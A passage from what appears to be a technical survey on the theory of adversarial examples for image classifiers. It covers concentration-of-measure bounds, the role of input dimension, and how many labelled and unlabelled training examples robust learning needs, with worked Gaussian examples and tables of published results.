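Unequal covariances complicate the problem even with two classes, because the ordinary Bayes boundary is then curved. Suppose both classes have mean 0 on a line, with standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The Bayes rule assigns the interval from $-0.216$ to $0.216$ to the narrow class and has a standard error of 10%. An attacker with a budget of 0.22 can move every narrow-class input out of that interval, so the robust error is 67%. Widening the interval to $\pm0.42$ lowers the robust error to 26%. According to Dobriban and colleagues, Richardson and Weiss studied the extreme case in many dimensions, where the smallest variance of one class tends to zero and almost all of that class ends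 up close to the ordinary Bayes boundary. The formula with a single shift $z$ requires both clouds to have the same shape, but Pydi and Jog found optimal robust classifiers for several one-dimensional cases with unequal variances.

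## What concentration of measure proves, and what it leaves out

The lowest robust error describes the best possible classifier. Concentration of measure implies that for any classifier that makes even a few mistakes on clean data, most inputs lie close to a misclassified input. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained or what its boundary looks like. This result is the main mathematical argument for the view that high-dimensional geometry causes adversarial examples.

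### From a 1% error rate to an error near half of all points

Draw inputs from a single Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $E$ be the set of inputs on which some classifier errs, and let $r$ be its probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the points within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $E$ have probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(r)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

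This reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(r)$. For $r = 1\%$, half of all points lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, and 99% lie within twice that distance.

These distances are the largest any classifier can achieve at a given error rate, because half-spaces grow the least among error sets of the same probability. Lowering the error rate increases the distances only slowly. The halfway distance is $3.09\sigma$ at an error rate of 0.1%, $4.75\sigma$ at one in a million and $6\sigma$ at one in a billion.

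A typical input has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $2.33\sigma$ looks tiny by comparison. It is 4.2% of the input's length at $d = 3072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and 0.6% at $d = 150{,}528$, the size of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. As with random noise, almost all of the input's length is parallel to a flat boundary, so extra dimensions increase it without changing the distance to an error.

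### Theorems for other distributions

Several groups have proved similar results for inputs that are not Gaussian, but they do not all define an adversarial example the same way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) set out three definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Robust error in the two-Gaussian model follows the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the label of the original input. Under the error-region definition, which Prescott and colleagues use, the answer must differ from the true label of the perturbed input. Under prediction change, the attack only has to change the classifier's answer. A perfect classifier has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. An attacker can still change its answer by pushing an input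 across the true boundary, which counts as a success under the other two definitions.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, apply the error-region definition to an artificial problem. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. If it errs on a share $r$ of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-r)/\sqrt d$. This is the Gaussian result rescaled, because each coordinate of a point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. They trained a network in 500 dimensions on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random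 points were 1.25 apart. Even for an error rate of one in ten million, the upper bound on the mean distance is about 0.23.

The argument does not need a sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves it for any concentrated space, meaning one where, for some distance $b$, enlarging any set of probability at least one half by $b$ leaves out less than $r$. Suppose at most half the space were within $b$ of the error set $E$. The remaining points would make up at least half, so enlarging them by $b$ would leave out less than $r$, and the enlarged set would have to touch $E$. But the remaining points are all more than $b$ away from $E$. So more than half the space is within $b$ of an error, and enlarging that region by another $b$ shows that more than $1-r$ of the space is within $2b$ of an error.

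One space of this kind consists of inputs with $d$ independent coordinates, where distance counts how many coordinates the attacker changes. By the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker can cause an error on half of all inputs by changing at most 128 of 3,072 coordinates, or 894 of 150,528. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) shows that nobody can improve the order of magnitude of such bounds. It also gives an algorithm that finds the changes in polynomial time, provided it can draw fresh inputs and check whether a point is an error. This setting assumes independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same.

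*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) allows for such correlations by assuming that a generator turns a Gaussian latent vector into each image. If moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, and no class holds more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within $2L$ of one that the classifier labels differently. Two classifiers that rarely disagree must also share many of the perturbations that change their labels. Because the result is about changes in prediction, whether or not they are errors, it applies even to perfect classifiers, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent coordinates.

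They also calculated the bound for a generator with 100 latent coordinates, trained on CIFAR-10. It implies that at least a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 10% of an image's typical length. The measured distance was only 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so this kind of geometry accounts for very little of their vulnerability.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, do without a generator. They take inputs in the unit cube and assume that the density of each class is nowhere more than $U$ times that of uniform noise. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of inputs that it either mislabels or would mislabel after an $\ell_2$ change of $\varepsilon$ is at least

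$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct using the proof.) With $U=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 99.3%, in a cube whose diagonal is 55 when $d=3072$. But $U=1$ means the images in the class look like television static. If each pixel in a class used only 90% of the brightness scale, $U$ would be $0.9^{-3072}$, or about $10^{140}$, and the bound would be negative until $\varepsilon$ reached about 10. By comparison, the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7.

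*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) uses the same corrupted-instance definition as Shafahi and colleagues, but starts from the clean error rate $r$ on one class at a time. The class may have any distribution that satisfies a certain transport inequality, as Gaussians do. The classifier's robust accuracy on that class must start to fall once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/r)}$. For a 1% error rate, this threshold is $3.03\sigma$, slightly looser than the exact Gaussian figure.

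*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a later bound that does not require the classifier to make errors on clean inputs, only that each class stays close to its centre. The bound applies when the attack budget is at least the distance between the two centres. It is of little use in the two-Gaussian model, because the lowest possible robust error is already one half at half that budget. Dohmatob presents the result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Gaussians as another effect of concentration in high dimension, but the bound weakens as $d$ grows. To guarantee a robust error of 40%, $\varepsilon$ must exceed the distance between the centres by $4.9\sigma$ in one dimension and by $9.4\sigma$ in 3,072 dimensions.

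### Where the dimension comes from

| Work | Assumed inputs | Definition | How $d$ enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error region | Each coordinate shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Independent coordinates | Error region | About $\sqrt d$ changes out of $d$ |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator | Prediction change | Only through the length of a typical image |
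| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the cube | Corrupted instance | Through $U$, for $\ell_2$ attacks |
| Dohmatob (2018) | Classes with a transport inequality | Corrupted instance | Not at all, in units of $\sigma$ |
| Dohmatob (2020) | Classes close to their centres | Corrupted instance | Weakens the $\ell_\infty$ Gaussian bound |

The Gaussian bound depends only on $r$ and $\varepsilon/\sigma$. The perturbation fell from 4.2% to 0.6% of the input's length only because the input became longer. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, which gives perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ or $1/\sqrt d$ depending on the scale of the inputs.

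Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that each pixel became a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels. They prove that this multiplies the $\ell_2$ change needed to fool every classifier by $b$. It also multiplies the $\ell_2$ norm of the picture by $b$, so the problem is exactly as hard as before. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became easier to attack on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the perturbation that networks tolerated grew in proportion to $b$, as the theorem predicts, so the extra weakness came from ordinary training. Digits with 3,136 pixels were also far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072 coordinates, a difference that dimension can't explain.

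Much of the remaining dependence on $d$ comes from limiting the attack by its $\ell_\infty$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ allows perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For the usual budget of 8/255, this maximum grows from 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image to 12.2 at $d=150{,}528$. The table shows the effect on linear classifiers that all have a clean error of 1%, with $\sigma=1$.

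| Weights | Attack | Robust error, $d=3072$ | Robust error, $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all coordinates | $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 3.8% | 94% |
| All on one coordinate | $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Any | $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=0.55$ | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The jump to 94% disappears if the attacker's $\ell_2$ length stays fixed or the classifier reads a single coordinate, so high dimension alone does not explain it. Dohmatob (2018) states that the critical $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for every classifier, but the single-coordinate classifier is a counterexample. Shafahi and colleagues are more careful. Their $\ell_\infty$ bound on the cube is no stronger than the $\ell_2$ bound and is usually uninformative for budgets below 1, and they point out that some sets really do grow about as slowly as the bound allows.

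A classifier can rely on a few coordinates only if they carry enough information. Dohmatob describes a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which one feature matches the label 70% of the time and all the others are Gaussian with a tiny mean $\eta$ in the direction of the label. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move their means from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, which makes them look exactly like the other class. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 2.3%, whereas one that uses only the strong feature keeps its 70% accuracy. As in the example with 1,600 weak coordinates, dimension matters here because it lets a classifier combine many weak features.

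For $\ell_2$ attacks, higher dimension can still make a bad classifier more vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a boundary that cuts the latent space into a checkerboard of unit cells. In 100 dimensions, at least 63% of points lie within 0.01 of a cell with the other label, and in 1,000 dimensions nearly all do. With a flat boundary through the middle, 0.8% of points are that close in any dimension. The isoperimetric bound sets a minimum on vulnerability, and a classifier can exceed that minimum by more in high dimension.

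### Two clouds do not concentrate as one

The impossibility argument started from a single Gaussian cloud, but a classification problem has at least two. Suppose the class means are $20\sigma$ apart. The half-space nearer the negative mean has probability one half. In a single cloud, expanding a half-space of that probability by $2.33\sigma$ would make it cover 99% of all points. In the mixture, the same expansion adds almost no points, because the region between the clouds is nearly empty. The best classifier's robust error against perturbations of up to $2.33\sigma$ is $\bar\Phi(7.67)$, about one in a hundred trillion, whether the dimension $d$ is 10 or 10 million.

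So the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives no useful bound at this perturbation budget when applied to the mixture as a whole. Fawzi and colleagues' smoothness condition fails too, because a generator that produces both clouds from one Gaussian has to jump between them or stretch the latent space steeply. Fawzi and colleagues themselves note that a model with a separate generator for each class is non-smooth.

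The isoperimetric inequality still applies to each class separately, but the conclusion changes. A classifier that mislabels 2% of the positive class and none of the negative class has an overall error of 1%. If its boundary is flat, a budget of $2.33\sigma$ raises its error on the positive class to 61%, while its error on the distant negative class stays at zero. The robust error is therefore about 30%, well below one half.

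The class-by-class bound also takes the clean error $r$ as given. For the optimal classifier with balanced classes, $r = \bar\Phi(\|\mu\|_2/\sigma)$, and substituting this into the bound gives exactly the lowest robust error, $\bar\Phi((\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$. In that case geometry determines how the overlap between the classes translates into robust error, and is not an additional cause of it.

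### No parameter count

None of these bounds contains $N$. They hold equally for a linear classifier and for a network with a trillion weights, so they cannot support the claim that the larger model is easier to attack. (The law of robustness does combine isoperimetry with a parameter count, but it concerns how smooth a network can be when it fits noisy labels.)

The number of parameters can still affect robustness in two ways. It may change the clean error $r$. If a larger network makes 0.1% errors where a smaller one makes 1%, its halfway distance rises from $2.33\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$, so the bound allows more robustness. The number of parameters may also change how the errors are arranged, and therefore how far the network falls short of the bound.

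The spheres are a small test of this. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, using anywhere from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. The smallest design had about half a million weights and the largest 29 million. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, and the large networks followed much the same curve as the small ones. This is only one artificial problem, but the results give no sign that larger networks are easier to attack when clean error is equal.

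### Raising the resolution of real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the geometric explanation by varying image resolution. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of 30 kinds of food, and images from ten AI generators that the network had to tell apart. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, using four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three kinds of defence.

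Before trying any attacks, they checked whether the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues could apply. They measured the volume of a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary, and wrote it as $e^{-\lambda d}$. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96. The density bound $U$ is then at least $e^{\lambda d}$, so the theorem gives no guarantee until the mean squared change per coordinate reaches about $\lambda/\pi$. Even at $\lambda=0.80$, this requires a typical change of half the brightness scale, while the successful attacks mostly changed pixels by around 1% or less.

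The exact values of $\lambda$ are somewhat uncertain. Images 96 pixels on a side have 27,648 dimensions, and some classes had only about 30,000 images, all of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. Such a sample makes the box look thin in some directions. Still, the correction would have to be enormous to make the theorem useful here.

Larger images were nonetheless easier to attack, as measured by the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the inputs it had classified correctly. Mean squared change is the perturbation's squared $\ell_2$ length divided by $d$, so it can fall as $d$ grows even if the perturbation gets longer. The table converts the results to $\ell_2$ lengths for the most robust network at each image size.

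| Pictures | Fall in mean squared change, 64 to 400 pixels | $\ell_2$ length at 64 | $\ell_2$ length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5.6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Seeds | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| AI generators | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

These results for real networks fall between two simple predictions. If extra pixels only enlarged the same picture, as with the enlarged digits, the mean squared change would stay constant and the perturbation's length would grow by a factor of 6.25. If the length stayed constant, as in the Gaussian bound with fixed $\sigma$ and clean error, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. The networks did become more fragile relative to the size of the picture, but the attacker needed a longer perturbation in every case.

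The food pictures give the cleanest comparison, because the same adversarially trained architecture was the most robust at all four sizes, while in the other two collections the most robust architecture varied with size. A convolutional network applies the same filters to a picture of any size, so $N$ stayed nearly fixed and the experiment is evidence about $d$, not about overparameterisation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

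They also extended the theorem to attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. Reaching a region that fills a share $V$ of the cube adds at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/V)/\pi}$ to the length of the change, which is about 1.5 for a region of 0.1% and does not depend on $d$. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed on average between 2.2 and 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones. As resolution increased, this ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6 for food but ended higher than it began for the AI generators.

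### Concentration as averaging

Concentration also has a different use in the analysis of training. A learned weight vector depends on the random training examples, so its robust error is random too. When there are many coordinates and examples, these random variations largely cancel. The simplest way to learn $w$ in the two-Gaussian model is to average $y\,x$ over the $n$ training examples, which gives $\mu$ plus noise. The squared length of this noise is close to $\sigma^2 d/n$, with a typical deviation of 2.6% at $d=3072$ and 0.4% at $d=150{,}528$. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use much more elaborate averaging of this kind to predict the robust error of a trained classifier.

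Concentration in this sense makes robust error predictable, but not necessarily high. With well-separated classes and plenty of data, the predicted error can be close to zero. A paper that relies on this kind of concentration therefore doesn't support the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable.

However, averaging can hide a badly learned classifier's errors from an ordinary test. One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks has an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients as its boundary, and it separates the two spheres perfectly only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on a steady supply of fresh points, all 500 coefficients fell in that range, and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When they limited it to a million examples, most of the coefficients were wrong. Its estimated error rate was still far below one in a billion, because a typical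 input spreads its length over all 500 directions and the errors cancel in the sum. An attacker can move the input towards the directions with the wrong coefficients, so that the errors no longer cancel. Both networks had the same inputs and number of weights, and differed only in their supply of training data.

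## Vulnerability caused by too few training examples

The network that learned the two spheres from a million points had too little data, and an ordinary test did not reveal it. The two-Gaussian model can fail in the same way, and a formula gives the size of the failure. A learner who does not know $\mu$ has to estimate it from $n$ examples, so the weights contain estimation error. This can raise the robust error far above the Bayes-optimal level while the standard error stays tiny. This excess, the sample-limited vulnerability, goes away with enough data, and the amount needed depends on the noise, the budget and the learner.

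### One example for accuracy, about √d for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied isotropic classes whose mean $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, as it does when every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. They let the noise $\sigma$ grow with the dimension, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$, and gave the attacker an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at most 1/4. Their learner uses the simple averaging rule, which estimates $\mu$ by

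$$\hat w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

When there is no attacker, one training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. If $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/(5\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)})$, the classifier learned from a single example has a standard error of at most $\beta$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-d/(8(\sigma^2+1))}$. The table lists this result alongside those for robust error.

| Result | Noise | Class mean | Examples |
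|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging has standard error of at most 1% | $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/10.7$ | Any of length $\sqrt d$ | $n\ge1$ |
| Averaging has robust error of at most 1%, for $\varepsilon\le\frac14d^{-1/4}$ | $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ | Any of length $\sqrt d$ | $n\ge1$ |
| Averaging has robust error of at most 1%, for $\frac14d^{-1/4}\le\varepsilon\le\frac14$ | $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ | Any of length $\sqrt d$ | $n\ge64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ |
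| Every learner has average robust error of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$ | Any $\sigma$ | Drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\ln d)$ |

When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the last limit is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$. For fixed $\varepsilon$, the upper and lower bounds therefore match up to a logarithmic factor, and robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$ examples. The lower bound applies to networks of any size and to learners with unlimited computing power.

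The constants are far apart, though. At $\sigma = d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, the theorems guarantee success with at least $4\sqrt d$ examples and failure with fewer than $\sqrt d/(131{,}072\ln d)$. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, these bounds are 4,000 and 0.0006. At this noise level, averaging is already robust with one example for $d$ up to about 600 million. The theorems show how the number of examples required grows with $d$, but to find the number itself we have to return to the exact formula for a linear classifier.

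### How estimation noise helps the attacker

Suppose $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\mu$ is all ones, $\sigma^2=250$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$. Then $\sigma \approx 15.8$, which is half of $d^{1/4}$ and therefore more noise than the upper bounds in the table allow.

Each learned weight is 1 plus Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2=250/n$. With a million coordinates, the random variations mostly cancel in the sums, and

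$$\hat w\cdot\mu\approx d,\qquad \|\hat w\|_2\approx\sqrt{d(1+\tau^2)},\qquad \|\hat w\|_1\approx d\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\tau$ it equals

$$m=\tau\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,e^{-1/(2\tau^2)}+1-2\Phi(-1/\tau).$$

Putting these into the formula for linear classifiers gives

$$\text{standard error}\approx\bar\Phi(A),\qquad \text{robust error}\approx\bar\Phi\big(A(1-\varepsilon m)\big),\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}.$$

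With one training example, $\tau=15.81$ and $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}=15.84$, so $A = 1000/(15.81\times15.84)=3.99$ and the standard error is 0.0033%. The average absolute weight is $m = 12.59+0.05=12.64$, so $\varepsilon m = 3.16$, and the attack lowers the argument from 3.99 to $3.99\times(1-3.16)=-8.62$. The robust error is 100% to more than fifteen decimal places.

A clean positive input scores 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 250,000, and the attacker can subtract 3,160,000. If the classifier used the true $\mu$, the average score would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about 15,800 and the attacker could subtract only 250,000. Estimation noise therefore multiplies the standard deviation by 16 and the amount the attacker can subtract by 12.6. Clean inputs are still almost always classified correctly, because the average score is about 4 standard deviations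 from the boundary, down from 63. But the attacker could already subtract a quarter of the average score with the true $\mu$, so any increase by a factor of more than 4 is enough to reverse its sign.

As with the spheres, the errors in the weights largely cancel on a clean input, leaving a total of order $\sqrt d$. But an attacker who picks the worst sign for each coordinate makes them add up to order $d$.

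More examples shrink the weights towards 1:

| $n$ | $A$ | $m$ | $A(1-m/4)$ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 12.64 | −8.62 | 100% |
| 5 | 8.86 | 5.70 | −3.76 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 12.40 | 4.07 | −0.21 | 58% |
| 11 | 12.98 | 3.89 | 0.37 | 36% |
| 12 | 13.54 | 3.73 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 15 | 15.05 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 17.21 | 2.93 | 4.59 | 0.0002% |

(At $n=10$ the robust error typically differs by two or three percentage points from one training set to the next. Elsewhere in the table the change is too small to affect the picture.)

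The robust error passes one half between 10 and 11 examples, where $m$ falls below 4. For noisy weights $m$ is close to $\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the crossover lies near

$$n\approx\frac2\pi\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2=0.637\times0.0625\times250\approx 10.$$

This formula does not contain $d$. The $\sqrt d$ in the theorems comes from letting $\sigma^2$ grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, which is roughly the largest noise variance at which one example is still enough for standard accuracy.

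The lowest robust error any classifier can reach here is $\bar\Phi(0.75\times1000/15.8)=\bar\Phi(47.4)$, which is below $10^{-490}$. The classes barely overlap even after the attacker has shifted them, so practically all of the robust error in the table comes from having too few training examples.

### Would a better learner need fewer examples?

Averaging is a crude method, which could account for part of the failure. The lower bound addresses this possibility by drawing $\mu$ from $\mathcal N(0,I)$. A learner who knows this prior can compute the posterior distribution of $\mu$ from the data. Its mean is the average $\hat w$ multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. Given the data, a new input of class $y$ is then Gaussian, with mean $y$ times the posterior mean.

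An attacker who subtracts the centre from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones makes the two classes identical. If no coordinate of the centre exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attack fits within the budget and no learner can do better than chance. The coordinates of the centre have standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, which is small when $n$ is much less than $\sigma^2$. The largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times this standard deviation, which is where the logarithm comes from. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the attack uses one perturbation per class and works on every learner, much as adversarial examples for one neural network often work on another.

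In the worked example this bound applies only up to $n=15.6/(8\times13.8)=0.14$, so it rules out nothing. But the argument requires the attacker to erase every coordinate, and that is more than the attacker needs. With one example, only about 75 of the million coordinates of the centre stick out beyond the budget. The attacker can erase the rest and trim those 75. Applying the soft-thresholding formula for the optimal error to the centre gives the lowest average robust error that any learner can reach when $\mu$ is drawn this way:

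| $n$ | Averaging | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 10% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.02% |

One example is too few for any learner, but averaging needs perhaps twice as many examples as necessary. The best learner gives zero weight to coordinates whose estimates are small, because these are mostly noise and an attacker can exploit them.

This table applies to a learner who knows only that $\mu$ came from a standard Gaussian. A learner who knew that $\mu$ was all ones would need no examples. Schmidt and colleagues mention prior knowledge as a way around their bound, and note that image networks already have some built into their architecture.

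### Inputs that are nearly black and white

The distribution of the data matters as much as the learner. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues make every coordinate either $+1$ or $-1$. Each class has a typical pattern, and each coordinate matches it with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount of order $d^{-1/4}$. As before, one example is enough for a standard error of 1%, but a linear classifier needs $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust even to perturbation budgets of order $d^{-1/4}$.

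A slightly non-linear classifier avoids the problem by first rounding every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, which undoes any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1, and then applying the linear rule learned from one example. Its robust error is at most 1%. No such trick exists for Gaussian inputs, because their coordinates can take any value and rounding would discard information.

The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried adding a fixed layer that acts much like rounding. Networks with this layer needed considerably fewer examples to reach the same robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have many intermediate shades, the layer made no significant difference.

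They also trained networks on subsets of several image collections. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took more data than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, a large collection of photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. An adversarially trained network using the full CIFAR-10 training set classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images, compared with 87% of test images when there was no attack. The large gap between training and test accuracy under attack suggests a shortage of data but does not prove one, because a different architecture or training method might generalise better from the same 50,000 images.

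### How fast robust error approaches its minimum

The $\sqrt d$ result covers small budgets, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and isotropic noise. Dan and colleagues allow any norm and any covariance, and study how quickly the robust error approaches the Bayes-optimal level. Their bounds depend on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio $r$.

Their learner estimates the mean and the covariance from the training data and puts them into the formula for the optimal robust weights. For large $n$, its robust error exceeds the optimum by at most the order of

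$$e^{-r^2/8}\,r\,\frac dn.$$

They also prove a minimax lower bound. Whatever the learner, its excess on the hardest problem with a given $r$ is at least of order $e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,d/n$, where the $o(1)$ term vanishes as $r$ grows. The two bounds nearly match, so doubling the data roughly halves the excess, and no method can improve on that rate.

The earlier account of averaging needs correcting because, with unlimited data, the average converges to $\mu$, which is usually not the robust optimum for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Dan and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 coordinates, unit noise and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. In one setting, the class mean was 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the others. By the linear formula, $w=\mu$ has a robust error of 37.2% in this setting, compared with an optimum of 30.9%. In the simulation, with up to 12,800 examples, the averaging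 rule's excess robust error stopped falling at a level above zero, while that of their own learner kept shrinking. This flaw doesn't appear in the all-ones example because equal coordinates make the standard and robust optima the same.

Ordinary classification with a standard signal-to-noise ratio of $r$ has a minimax excess of almost the same form as robust classification, of order $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$ up to factors of $r$. Two problems with the same ratio therefore need about the same amount of data, whether or not there is an attacker. The attacker slows learning by lowering the ratio. For $\ell_2$ attacks and unit noise, this multiplies the excess by roughly $e^{\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 12, so a robust classifier needs about 12 times as many examples as an ordinary one to come equally close to its optimum.

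These rates apply when $n$ is large compared with $d$. The learner has to invert its estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer than $d$ examples. In the worked example, $r = 94.9$, and the formula would give an excess near $e^{-1125}$ times $d/n$, which is negligible even for $n=1$. But the actual robust error of averaging with one example is 100%. The result of Dan and colleagues therefore does not replace the $\sqrt d$ threshold, which concerns learning from few examples in very many dimensions.

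### Examples without labels

Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Estimating a million weights accurately takes many inputs, but once a rough classifier exists, it can label further inputs.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for the regime of Schmidt and colleagues. Their procedure, self-training, has two steps. It averages the labelled examples to get a rough classifier, uses that classifier to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, and then averages the inputs with the guessed labels. If $\hat y_i$ is the guess for input $i$, the final weights are

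$$\hat w=\Big(\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i\hat y_iy_i\Big)\mu+\text{averaged noise},$$

where $\tilde n$ is the number of unlabelled inputs. Wrong guesses shrink the coefficient of $\mu$ but do not change its direction. The proof only needs the coefficient to be at least 1/6, which corresponds to 58% correct guesses, and the noise averages out as $\tilde n$ grows.

In the notation used here, about $\sigma^4/d$ labelled examples are enough to train a rough classifier. Adding $288\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ unlabelled inputs guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. With labelled data alone, the corresponding guarantee requires $4\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples. Both guarantees hold only if $\varepsilon^2d/\sigma^2$ exceeds some constant, so the dimension must be high relative to the noise. In the worked example, the formulas give 4,500 unlabelled or 63 labelled inputs, both more than necessary.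 The classifier learned from one labelled example there misclassifies 0.0033% of inputs. It labels 20 further inputs without a mistake 99.9% of the time, and the final classifier is then exactly the one that 20 labelled examples would have given.

Other groups reached the same conclusion in the same year. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, show that when $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$, one label and a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the two-Gaussian model this is the direction of $\mu$, up to sign, so labels are needed only to determine the sign.

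The unlabelled inputs have to come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues consider a pool in which only a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is relevant and the rest is noise centred at zero. The number of relevant inputs needed then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and the size of the whole pool by $1/\alpha^2$. If half of the pool is irrelevant, the pool has to be four times as large.

On real images, extra unlabeled examples raised robust accuracy nearly as much as extra labeled ones. The table gives the share of test images still classified correctly under each group's attack.

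| Experiment | Labelled images only | Extra images, no labels | Extra images, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 extra (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 extra (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 extra (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

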